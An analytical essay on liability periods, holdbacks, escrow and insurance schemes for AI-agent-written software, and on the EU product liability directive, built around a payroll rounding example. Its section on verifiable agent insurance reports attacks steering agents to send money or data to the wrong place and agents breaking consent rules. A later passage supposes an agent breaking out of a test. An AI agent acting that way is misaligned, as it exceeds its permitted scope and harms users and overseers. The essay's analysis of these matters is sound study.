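The bill would probably not help the payroll client. It defines harm to include financial injury, and its headings refer to harm "to business or consumer", but the section on who may sue lists only individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general. If the code had underpaid the workers, they could have sued within four years of when they should have noticed the harm. They would mostly have to sue the AI system's developer. A deployer, a firm that uses or operates the system, is liable mainly if it substantially modified or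 misused the system, or if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. An agent provider that builds its product on a rented model might count as a developer or a deployer.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed its status as introduced. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Members of Congress have since turned to AI agents in particular. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make operators and developers liable for hacking by AI agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) covers a draft from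 Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

### The objection that discovery dates never settle

Opponents say that a discovery rule replaces a date anyone can read off a contract with an argument about someone's state of mind. The Privy Council came close to conceding this in *Hamlin*, where it said it was not "possible to define the moment more accurately". The owner sued in 1990 and got a final decision in 1996, after five days of argument in London, according to ICLR's *Invercargill City Council v Hamlin* (1996). Part of that time was spent on whether the council owed him a duty at all, so the case overstates how long a dispute over the date alone would take.

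Both sides can have good reason to spend heavily on disputing when the client could have known about the harm, because a lot of money can depend on that date. Suppose the accountant had found the rounding after eight years, when the overpayments had reached about $2.1 million. An English client that first had the required knowledge then would have three more years to sue in negligence. But if a court decided that an ordinary reconciliation would have exposed the fault in month 3, the claim would have expired in month 72, two years before the accountant looked.

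Few claims would require an expensive argument about what the client knew. A client can't discover harm before it happens, so a suit filed within the basic period, six years in England or four under the AI LEAD Act, is in time whatever the client knew. A client that finds a fault in month 14 and sues within a year or two never has to prove what it knew. The argument arises only when a fault surfaces late or the client delays. If the clock started at delivery, many of those clients would have no claim.

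The objection is strongest against a discovery rule without an outer limit, such as the one in the AI LEAD Act, because the provider can never be sure that its liability for a job has ended. An outer limit solves this, but a long one requires a lot of record-keeping. Under a fifteen-year limit, a provider that sells 200 integrations a year would have to keep records for 3,000 jobs to defend against claims on perhaps a handful. Parliament chose fifteen years with buildings in mind, and firms replace most software well before then. A shorter limit would preserve the discovery rule for most clients that could use it and let the provider delete its logs much sooner.

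## The case for holding back part of the payment

A time limit, whether it runs from delivery or discovery, only preserves the client's right to sue, which is worth little when the loss is small. If the payroll error had cost the client $4,000 instead of $300,000, a lawsuit would have cost more than it recovered. With a holdback, the client already has the money if a fault appears before the holdback period ends, and the provider is the one who has to ask for it.

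A holdback also gives the provider a date on which it can expect the rest of its fee. It normally supplements liability, so a client that keeps $4,000 can still sue for the other $296,000 unless the contract prevents it.

### Retainage in construction

Suppose a builder agrees to put up a $1 million building with 5% retainage, on the usual British pattern. The builder bills the client each month for completed work. On a bill of $100,000, the client pays $95,000 and keeps $5,000, so it holds $50,000 by the end of the work. When the building is fit to use, the client pays half of that, $25,000, and a defects period starts, often lasting six or twelve months. During this period, the builder must repair the faults the client reports. The client then inspects the building again, the builder fixes any faults found, and the client pays the last $25,000. If the builder doesn't come back, the client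 can hire someone else and deduct the cost. American contracts commonly hold 5% to 10% and release most or all of it around completion.

This arrangement mostly helps get the job finished. A builder that has done 98% of a job has little left to earn there and would rather move its crew to the next site. The retained money makes it worth coming back to hang the last doors. It also covers faults that show up in the first year, such as a roof that leaks in its first winter, but it does almost nothing about faults that stay hidden longer. The owner of the Virginia stadium would have paid out any normal retainage years before it learned of the empty conduits. The payroll client released its holdback eight months before the accountant found the rounding.

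### What builders object to

Builders complain first about cash flow. A builder with a 4% profit margin and 5% retainage reaches the end of a job having spent more than it has received. Subcontractors can wait much longer, because when they are paid in full often depends on the whole project. A firm that pours the foundations in month 2 of a two-year project may not receive the last few per cent of its payment until month 36.

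Builders also complain about insolvency. The client usually keeps the retained money in its own bank account, so if the client fails, the builder becomes an unsecured creditor for money it has already earned. When the British contractor Carillion collapsed in January 2018, it was holding retentions that its subcontractors had already earned.

Legislators have started to side with the builders. California's Senate Bill 61 caps retainage at 5% in most private construction contracts signed since 1 January 2026, where 10% had been common. The UK government plans to ban the practice in construction through the Commercial Payments Bill, as Dickson discusses in *The proposed ban on construction retentions*. The bill was not yet law at the end of September 2026. According to Salvador (2026), in *UK late-payment bill would cap terms and strengthen suppliers' rights*, it finished its report stage in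 the House of Lords on 15 September and had a third reading scheduled for 20 October.

Clients would then need other security, such as a performance bond, in which a third party promises to pay if the builder fails to perform, or a letter of credit from a bank. Lawyers warn in Law360's *Retentions Ban Leaves Construction Facing A Risk Gap* that developers might struggle to get the same protection from these. One likely reason is that a client can keep cash it already holds but has to persuade someone else to pay out on a bond.

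The proposed ban concerns construction contracts, so it wouldn't stop a client from holding back part of the payment for software. But the same bill would set a 60-day limit on payment terms in many business contracts, and a provider might argue that a two-year holdback exceeds that limit. The answer would probably depend on whether the money counts as due before the holdback ends.

Agent providers have a weaker complaint than builders about cash flow. A provider that sells 200 payroll integrations a year and leaves $4,000 with each client for two years has $1.6 million outstanding. If its capital costs 10% a year, it pays $160,000 a year to finance that amount, or 2% of its $8 million in sales. A young company that pays 30% for capital would lose 6% of sales, which is a lot but not ruinous if it can raise its price. The insolvency complaint applies equally to agent providers and builders.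 Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until an agreed condition is met, would solve most of that problem.

### How long to wait

Builders settled on six or twelve months by custom. *Only time will tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2017) examines how long a payer should wait, a question that also arises with bankers' bonuses. In the model, the worker chooses once, at the start, whether to work carefully or carelessly. The payer can't see that choice and learns about it only from later signals, such as faults. The payer can withhold pay but can't fine the worker, who is more impatient for money than the payer, perhaps because the worker borrows at a higher rate.

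If both sides care only about expected amounts, the payer should release the deferred money only if the worker's record is the one that most strongly indicates careful work, which is usually a record with no faults. A longer wait makes a clean record better evidence, but it also costs the payer more, because the worker values delayed money less.

*Only Time Will Tell* (Inderst and Opp, 2019), a later version of the paper, gives a precise measure of the evidence. It divides the chance that careless work would have stayed free of faults this long by the same chance for careful work, then subtracts the result from one. At delivery the measure is zero, because neither kind of work has had time to fail. If careless work has a 30% chance of a clean first year and careful work a 90% chance, the measure after a year is two-thirds. The deferred pay has to be worth at least the extra cost of care divided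 by this measure. If the extra care is a $2,000 test, the client would have to defer a payment worth at least $3,000 to the provider.

The best payment date depends on what the payee could earn elsewhere. If it could earn little, the payer can reduce the deferred pay to the minimum that preserves the incentive. It should pay that amount on a single date, when the measure of evidence, discounted for the payee's extra impatience, is highest. Until then, each further month strengthens the evidence by a larger percentage than it raises the cost of delay.

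A simplified example, with invented numbers that do not come from the paper, shows what sort of dates this produces. Suppose faults come to light at constant rates, and careless work produces *d* more of them per year than careful work. Let *r* be the gap between the payee's and the payer's yearly discount rates. After *t* years, the measure of evidence is 1 − e^(−dt), and its growth rate is d / (e^(dt) − 1). That rate falls over time, and the payer should stop waiting once it has dropped to *r*:

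best date = (1/d) × ln(1 + d/r)

| Extra faults per year from careless work (d) | Payee's extra discount rate (r) | Best release date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 5.5 years |
| 1 | 10% | 2.4 years |
| 4 | 10% | 11 months |
| 4 | 30% | 8 months |

The twelve-month holdback used for builders would be about right for work whose faults appear every few months, but much too short for code that goes wrong once every few years.

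The same example gives the amount to hold back. Assume that careful work never fails, careless work produces one fault a year on average, the client doesn't discount future money and the provider does so at 10%. The provider loses the whole holdback if a fault surfaces before the release date. For the provider to find a $2,000 test worth running, the client has to hold back these amounts:

| Release date | Holdback needed |
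|---|---|
| 6 months | $5,340 |
| 12 months | $3,500 |
| 2.4 years | $2,800 |
| 5 years | $3,320 |

With these numbers, the payroll client's $4,000 would be too little for a six-month holdback but enough for a twelve-month one. Releasing the money at any point between two and three years costs at most 2% more than the minimum, so the exact date isn't critical.

### When the provider can walk away

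The result changes if the provider has plenty of other work and insists on a package worth the full $40,000 to it today. The value of the pay is then fixed, and the client only has to choose the cheapest timing. In the same example, the client would do best to hold back the whole $40,000 for about 19 days. Careless work has a 5% chance of failing in that time, and 5% of $40,000 is $2,000, the cost of the test. The client would have to add about $206 to the price to make up for the delay, compared with about $596 if it paid most of the price at once and deferred only the smaller sum for 2.4 years.

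Few providers would accept such terms, because they have wages and computing bills to pay and would not want to risk the whole fee on three weeks passing without a reported problem. The 2019 version of the paper finds that when the payee dislikes risk, the payer should spread the payment over more dates and outcomes.

Two payment dates can be best even when neither side dislikes risk, if the evidence arrives in bursts. Payroll is a plausible case. Testing and the first few pay runs expose some faults in the first month, then few others may come to light until someone reconciles the year's wages. The client would pay a large part early, mainly to make the job worth taking, and a smaller part after the yearly reconciliation, to reward care. The British building practice of releasing half the retained money at completion and half after the defects period also uses two dates, although builders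 arrived at it by bargaining, and the second date comes too early for most hidden faults.

### Rare faults and early settlements

The holdback calculated above is large enough only if careless work always fails eventually, and much of it never does. In the earlier payroll provider example, skipping the test leaves a fault in only one job in twenty. If those faults surface at the same rate as before, the best release date is still 2.4 years, but the holdback has to be twenty times as large, about $56,000, which is more than the entire price.

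A 10% holdback does little to make this provider careful. It puts $4,000 at risk with a 5% probability, so the expected loss is at most $200, and the provider saves money by skipping the $2,000 test. Full liability for the loss would make the test well worth paying for, if the provider can still pay when the claim comes. Holdbacks suit faults that are common and fairly cheap, while rare and expensive faults need some form of liability that can exceed the price of the work.

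The theory also depends on both sides keeping to the release date. Hoffmann and his co-authors assume that the payer can commit to a long contract, and note that the parties would otherwise have room to renegotiate. Once the work is done, delaying payment can no longer make the provider more careful, so the delay only wastes value. A provider owed $4,000 in two years might accept $3,400 now, and the client might prefer to save $600. If providers expect such offers, the holdback loses much of its effect on how they work. An escrow agent instructed to ignore early settlements would help, and so would a computer program that controls the money, which some recent proposals for AI agents use.

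### Escrow for an agent's job

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding and releasing money for an agent's job. The client and the provider first sign an agreement that fixes the task, the fee, the acceptance criteria and the time allowed for claims. The client then puts the fee into escrow. After the provider delivers, an evaluator checks the result against the agreement, and the escrow either pays the provider or refunds the client.

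Holding the fee in escrow isn't enough if the agent needs the client's own money before anyone can check the result. In that case, the standard adds an underwriter, which charges a premium and promises to repay certain losses. In the paper's example, an agent converts $10 to Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The underwriter charges $0.20 and requires the provider to deposit $1 as collateral.

The paper simulates 5,000 jobs of this second kind, with made-up failure rates that average 15%. When the premium matched the expected loss, clients' average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When the premium was twice the expected loss, the underwriter stayed solvent, but fewer clients bought cover and losses fell by only 24%. The simulation assumes that everyone learns the true outcome after the job, so it can't show how well the standard would work for a hidden fault.

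The payroll integration would fall under plain fee escrow, because the agent writing it never touches the client's money. The paper treats defective delivery in such jobs as "observable after execution". The rounding error wasn't observable then, so an evaluator that ran the agreed tests would have released all $40,000 at once, leaving the client with less security than an ordinary 10% holdback would. The parties could write a later evaluation or a longer claim period into their agreement, but the standard includes no guidance on how long that period should be.

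### Windows measured in days

Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, cover a neighbouring case, in which a buyer's agent orders a flight, a repair or a piece of freelance work. The buyer's money goes into an escrow run by a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. The escrow pays the seller once there is evidence of delivery, and the time the buyer has to challenge the payment depends on the evidence:

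- If the blockchain itself can confirm delivery, there is no challenge period.
- For shipped orders and confirmed bookings with a recorded receipt, the buyer has about 24 hours.
- For on-site services, custom orders and invoices that rest on the seller's word, it has about 72 hours.
- For freelance work and other things that depend on quality, the escrow waits until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules.

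The escrow allows refunds under the seller's own cancellation rules for longer, by default for 30 days or the seller's cancellation period, whichever is greater. After that it refuses them. Mohammadkhani and his co-authors state that this deadline applies only to the escrow, and that a seller may still legally owe a refund or a warranty repair. Their August 2026 draft is a specification, and they have not yet measured a working deployment.

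The protocol also has a rolling reserve, which is similar to retainage. The operator keeps a fraction of each sale and releases it when the refund period for that sale ends. Because the reserve pools money from many sales, it could in principle cover a loss larger than the holdback on any single job. If the payroll provider left 10% of every sale in a common reserve for two years, the reserve would hold $1.6 million, enough to pay five clients' $300,000 losses in full. With one faulty job in twenty, the provider would have about ten such losses a year, so even this reserve would run short, and it would be far too small if all 200 copies had the same error. Under the protocol's actual rules, the reserve would hold far less because money leaves it after about 30 days, and no buyer could get back more than the price.

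### Promises that a program can check

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for insurance that pays out when an agent breaks a rule, rather than when its work has bad results. The provider first registers a promise, which is a rule that a program can check against a record of what the agent did. For example, the provider might promise that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a given list. The provider also sets a payout for each breach and deposits a reserve, from which a program on a blockchain makes the payments. If the payout is 0.1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, a reserve of 1 ether covers ten successful claims before the provider has to add money. To change a registered promise, the provider must register a new one.

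While the agent works, software records every tool call, such as an email sent or a file deleted. After each call, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far. The provider keeps the record itself but can't alter it later without detection, because the user has the fingerprints.

A user who suspects a breach files a challenge and posts a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails. The provider then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. If the provider sends nothing, or the record doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins as if the verifier had found a breach. Otherwise the verifier runs the rule against the record, and the program pays the user if there was a breach or returns the money to the reserve if there wasn't.

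The three-day rule is a good answer to the argument that liability should end early because a defendant's records are lost over time. Under the rule, the provider loses if the records are gone, so it has a reason to keep them for as long as anyone can still file a claim. Storage is the main cost, as recording a session and committing its fingerprints costs less than a cent.

The team tested the system on three collections of agent tasks, in which 709 runs contained a violation. It caught at least one violation in 63.6% of those runs, and in 79.8% after the team changed two of the test setups so that agents recorded things like user consent in a structured form. The system raised false alarms in about 7% of clean runs.

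The averages combine very different results. On a test in which attackers tried to make agents send money or data to the wrong place, the system caught 92% to 94% of the successful attacks. On simulated customer service, where the rules concern eligibility and consent, it caught 16% to 19% of violations before the change and 58% to 63% after. The third collection had only eight violations, and the system caught three. Rules about who received what are easy to check, but most faults in professional work don't break rules of that kind.

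Under the time limits in the paper's appendix, a user can challenge a session until 30 days after the system commits its final record, or until 30 days after the provider retires the promise, whichever comes first. If the system never commits a final record, only the second limit applies. The provider can withdraw what is left of the reserve 30 days after it retires the promise, if no claim is open.

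| Scheme | Money at stake | Who decides | How long the client has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Risk Standard | The fee, plus collateral and an underwriter's cover for some jobs | An evaluator applying the signed agreement | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Agentic Settlement Protocol | The price, backed by a reserve from the seller's other sales | The buyer, the seller's system or an arbiter, depending on the goods | Usually up to 72 hours to challenge delivery, and 30 days or more for refunds |
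| Verifiable agent insurance | A reserve that the provider deposits | A verifier running a fixed rule on the record | 30 days after the session, or less if the provider retires the promise |

### Late harm under these schemes

The payroll client would have got nothing from verifiable agent insurance. The session in which the agent wrote the code ended at delivery, so the right to challenge it expired 13 months before the accountant found the error. Finding the error earlier would not have helped, because code that rounds every shift up breaks none of the rules the prototype can check. Those rules cover destructive actions without permission, actions outside the agreed scope, payments to the wrong merchant or above a cap, messages to the wrong recipients, and too many actions.

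The scheme would work better if the provider's agent ran the payroll every week. The provider could promise that no worker's pay would exceed the recorded hours times the hourly rate, and the agent's record would contain both numbers. A client that checked would have a valid claim after the first pay run. A client that waited 14 months could challenge only the last four or five of the 60 runs, because each run would be a separate session with its own 30 days to make a claim.

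A provider could extend the 30 days to 30 months, but it would have to keep the records and leave the reserve in place for all that time, which is roughly the cost retainage imposes on a builder. The harder problem is that someone has to write the rule in advance, and a provider that had thought to promise correct rounding would probably have tested for it.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in the more ambitious scheme they describe in *Resourced Authority*. In the scheme, people affected by an AI agent put money behind letting it run or stopping it, and the result decides how much computing power it gets. The firm that deploys the agent deposits a bond, which it loses if an adjudicator finds that the agent did harm and the finding survives a period for challenges and appeals. Chandra and colleagues say the mechanism suits cases with a credible way to establish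 the outcome, such as whether a power grid stayed up, and is unsuitable "where harm is diffuse, delayed, or contested".

Two details of the model would make it handle latent harm less well than the caveat suggests. The forfeited bond goes only to harmed people who had paid to oppose the agent, and someone who can't yet see a problem has no reason to do that. The model also caps the firm's liability at the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits, so if a harm came to light after the firm got its bond back, the victim could have no one to claim from.

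A client that wants a holdback to cover faults that appear late would do better to tie the release dates to its own checks than to accept a standard 30 days or six months. The payroll client might have released $2,000 after the first quarter's reconciliation and the other $2,000 after the annual audit in month 15. It would then still have held $2,000 when the accountant found the rounding error, though that is less than 1% of what the error had cost.

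## The case for liability that lasts as long as the provider keeps control

Suppose the payroll provider had run its software on its own servers instead of handing over the code. The same rounding error would cost its 200 clients a total of $1 million a week, and the provider could end the loss by correcting one line, which no client could do. If the provider's liability ended a fixed time after delivery, it could leave the error in place after that at no cost to itself.

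Supporters of control-based liability tie the provider's responsibility to its power to fix the work. They argue that software its maker still updates is never finished in the way a building is, so delivery is a poor starting date for the liability period. The main arguments for ending liability early are also much weaker when the provider still runs the program, because it has the records, made the changes itself and can reduce its exposure by repairing faults.

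The provider might have missed the rounding for years, even though it could have fixed it. But it sees complaints and wage data from all 200 clients, so it has a better chance of noticing a pattern than any one of them.

### Control in the EU's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) puts part of this argument into law. It makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products, including software, without proof that they were careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. A correction in May 2026 fixed an error in the original text that would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive.

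Article 4 defines "manufacturer's control" as supplying or approving updates, added components or modifications, or being able to supply updates, even if the manufacturer never does.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A court normally considers what people could expect when the product went on the market, but if the manufacturer kept control of it, the court considers what they could expect when that control ended. A heating app launched in 2027 and updated until 2033 would have to meet the expectations of 2033. A better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

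The court also considers whether the product can keep learning. According to the European Union's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Article 11 normally lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after launch. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, a connected digital service, a substantial modification or a lack of the updates needed to keep the product safe, and this was within the manufacturer's control. But the manufacturer is not responsible if it supplied the update and the owner did not install it.

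A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The recitals apply this test to the whole period of control. Suppose no audit tool could find a certain fault until 2029. A provider that gave up control in 2027 could use the defence, but one still sending updates in 2029 probably could not. Member states may remove this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

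### Three, ten and twenty-five years

Article 16 gives an injured person three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable firm. Article 17 adds an expiry period (the directive's name for a repose period) of ten years from the product's launch, or twenty-five years for personal injuries that are slow to emerge. A substantial modification starts a new expiry period.

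For example, suppose an agent writes an app that controls home heating, and the provider sells it to households under its own name.

| Date | What happens | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The provider launches the app and a family installs it. | The ten years start. |
| June 2030 | A routine update introduces a fault that can overheat the boiler. | The provider is responsible for the fault, though the app was sound in 2027. The ten years keep running. |
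| November 2035 | The boiler overheats and a fire damages the house. | The family has a claim. |
| February 2036 | An investigator traces the fire to the app. | The three years start. |
| March 2037 | The ten years end. | The family loses its claim unless it has already sued. |

The family has 13 months to sue instead of three years. If the provider had substantially modified the app in January 2032, a new expiry period would last until January 2042, and the family would have the full three years. If fumes from the boiler had caused an illness that took years to show symptoms, the expiry period for that claim would last until March 2052.

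The directive's ten-year limit can therefore end a provider's liability while the provider still controls the app and updates it every month. The recitals justify the limit on the grounds that products age and safety standards rise. That is a good reason to release the maker of a washing machine, but a weaker reason to release a provider that keeps rewriting its program.

It is also unclear when the ten years start for hosted software. Each washing machine reaches the market on its own date, whereas thousands of customers may share one running copy of a program. If the period starts when the first customer signs up, someone who joins nine years later gets one year of protection. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the practical effect of Germany's new rules on apps and updates to become clear only with the first court rulings.

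Restarting the liability period after a substantial modification raises a similar problem for AI agents. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. A provider that replaces its agent's underlying language model twice a year could mention such replacements in its first risk assessment and might then never restart the period. Continuous learning can also count as a substantial modification. The new period then starts when the modification is made, which may be hard to date if the system changes a little every day.

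### Who gets nothing

The payroll client has no claim under the directive, because only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim. They can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used even partly for work, and money lost without any of the harms above.

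If the code had rounded shifts down, the harmed parties would have been workers, who are natural persons, but they would have lost only wages. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade press article, discusses this gap alongside JPMorgan Chase's 13 October warning that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

Where the directive applies, Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a cap equal to twelve months' fees would not reduce the family's claim for its house. The payroll client would have to rely on claims under national contract and negligence law, which the directive leaves in place, or write a control-based rule into its contract.

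### Advice, source code and the manufacturer

According to the recitals, software is a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Information, such as e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software", is not a product.

The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar line in 2021, in a case under the 1985 directive. An Austrian newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a bad reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An agent's written advice looks much like that column, but the agent is software, so an injured person could argue that the defect lay in the program that produced the advice.

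Agents usually deliver source code, the text that programmers read and edit. When a client has ordered code to run it, I doubt many courts would be persuaded if the provider argued that it supplied only this text and that the client turned it into a running program. This is because, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution".

The agent can't be the manufacturer, because Article 4 limits the role to natural and legal persons. The provider is the obvious candidate because it develops the software. But a firm can also be a manufacturer if it has a product designed, puts its own name on one or develops one for its own use. If a hotel orders agent-written software to run its lifts and a lift injures a guest, the guest might have a claim against both the hotel and the provider.

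The model developer's liability depends on how the provider delivers the work. In a hosted agent, the model is arguably a component of the product, and the maker of a defective component is liable if it makes the whole product defective. Code that the client takes away does not contain the model, so the developer's role is closer to that of a firm that sold a lathe to a parts maker.

A client can also become a manufacturer later. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others takes on the manufacturer's liability. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) applies this rule to firms that copy an open-source project, rebuild it and sell it to customers as their own.

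### Handed-over code and hosted agents

A provider's control over code it hands over probably ends at delivery if it has no access to the client's systems and no maintenance contract. If the provider keeps a login that lets it change the client's code, control probably continues even if it never logs in. The question is harder when the provider could only email a corrected file. Almost any programmer could do that, so if it were enough, control would hardly ever end. Courts will therefore probably require some working arrangement for delivering updates.

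Control is much clearer for a hosted agent. The provider keeps it until it shuts the service down or transfers it to someone else.

Ordinary contract law already treats delivered code and hosted services differently. A provider that hands over faulty code normally breaks its promise once, at delivery, but one that promises to calculate wages every week breaks its promise each time it gets them wrong. Each breach usually starts its own limitation period. Suppose the rounding error went unnoticed for ten years and cost the client $260,000 a year, or $2.6 million in total. In England, a client that held the code itself would have no contract claim left, but a client of the hosted service could still sue for the last six years of losses, or $1.56 million.

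This gives the client of a hosted service much of what supporters of control-based liability want, without a new statute. It doesn't help with losses from more than six years ago, and the provider can still cap damages by contract.

### Duties to patch and to warn

The directive makes a manufacturer liable for some missing updates but does not require it to supply any. A separate law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, does require security updates for digital products. Manufacturers must handle security vulnerabilities during a support period that reflects how long users can expect to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less time. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

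The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced that the Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most other duties follow on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

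The Act protects business buyers as well as consumers, so it could cover the payroll integration. But a rounding error is not a security vulnerability, and regulators enforce the Act with orders and fines, which do not compensate anyone. The Act can still help someone claiming under the directive, because a court presumes a product defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

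The Act covers hosted services less fully. According to the definitions in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, the Act covers a manufacturer's remote data processing only if the product would lose one of its functions without that processing. This includes the manufacturer's servers that an app depends on, but generally not a service that customers use only through a browser. The duty to provide years of security updates therefore applies most clearly to installed software, which the provider controls less than a hosted service.

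American product law imposes a narrower duty after sale. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the company learned that the power brakes on some new Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair the cars that came in but did not warn the owners. One of these cars badly injured a mechanic, and the Michigan Supreme Court held that the company had a duty to warn once it discovered the danger.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of American law, set out a general version in 1998. A seller must warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. That is the case when all four of these conditions hold:

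- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people at risk and can assume that they don't know about it.
- A warning can reach them effectively.
- The risk is great enough to justify the cost of warning them.

A software provider with its customers' email addresses would easily meet the second and third conditions. However, the rule covers injury and property damage rather than purely financial loss, and not every state has adopted it. It also doesn't generally require the seller to recall or repair the product.

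The duty can outlast a repose period that runs from the sale. In *Erickson Air-Crane v. United Technologies* (1987), the Oregon Supreme Court held that the state's repose period for defective products did not apply to negligence after the sale. Such a claim depends on what the seller failed to do later, which is close to the principle behind control-based liability.

### Whether the rule rewards abandoning products

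If liability for new faults ends when control ends, a provider can escape it by giving up control. Suppose 10,000 households have bought the heating app for a single payment. New security holes will cause $400,000 of injury and property damage a year if nobody patches them, and $50,000 if the provider does. Patching costs $100,000 a year.

| Provider's choice | Spent on patches | Harm the provider pays for | Harm the households bear |
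|---|---|---|---|
| Keep control and patch | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Keep control but stop patching | $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Give up control | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |

Liability makes patching the better choice for a provider that keeps control. But giving up control costs the provider nothing, even though the total harm is then highest. The objection that liability encourages providers to give up control is therefore serious for software sold for a single payment. It is weaker for subscriptions, because a provider that gave up control would also lose its income. If 10,000 households each paid $20 a year, the provider would take in $200,000 a year and have a reason to keep control.

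A provider that gives up control remains liable for defects that existed at launch. Neglecting the app doesn't end its control, because control is defined by the ability to supply updates. The Cyber Resilience Act closes part of the remaining gap by requiring security support, usually for at least five years, but after that the provider again has an incentive to give up control.

Under the recitals, updates short of a substantial modification do not change the original expiry period, so a provider can fix faults for ten years without extending it. The period restarts if the provider adds something that changes the product and its dangers. A provider that launched in 2027 and added a risky function in 2036 would be exposed to liability until 2046. The complaint that the rule restarts the period for those who maintain their products is therefore only partly right.

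That seems fair for the new function, but the new period appears to cover the whole product, including nine-year-old code that the update didn't change. An outside firm that substantially modifies someone else's product can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not affect, but the directive gives the original manufacturer no matching defence. A better rule would restart the ten years only for defects connected with the modification.

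### The unfinished EU debate

EU member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Another twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). According to Januschewsky, it passed the law that day and Germany published it on 27 October, so at least four of the 27 states have finished. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

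A person injured in a country that misses the deadline can't normally rely on the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. States can't make up for the delay by offering longer protection, because the directive bars them from setting stricter or looser rules on the matters it covers unless it expressly allows them.

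The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people and companies bring claims under national law for harm caused by someone's fault involving an AI system. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The payroll client might have benefited if national law allowed it to claim for financial loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

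*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the withdrawal split the centrist parties in the European Parliament during a debate in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called it "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full rulebook.

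The centre-right is not united on this. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, lists the German member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. Voss belongs to the same group as Kokalari.

Van Sparrentak's demand responds to a gap in the 2024 directive, which exempts a manufacturer that proves it did not put the product on the market or into service. A company whose agent breaks out of a test could therefore argue that the directive does not apply. Reviving the 2022 proposal would not settle how long providers stay liable, because that proposal left limitation periods to national law.

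## How late faults in AI-written code come to light

The payroll case uses an invented figure of 14 months for the time a fault takes to surface, but the real times matter to every position on liability. A twelve-month cut-off does clients little harm if nearly all faults surface within a year, but a lot if many appear in the third year. Public software projects are the best source of real figures, because they date every change to their code and their maintainers often record which earlier change a repair corrects.

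### From a change to its repair

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents Foresight-SWE, a collection of 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change introduced a fault and the second repaired it. The median gap between the two changes was 88 days, the mean was 158, and the longest was 1,215, more than three years.

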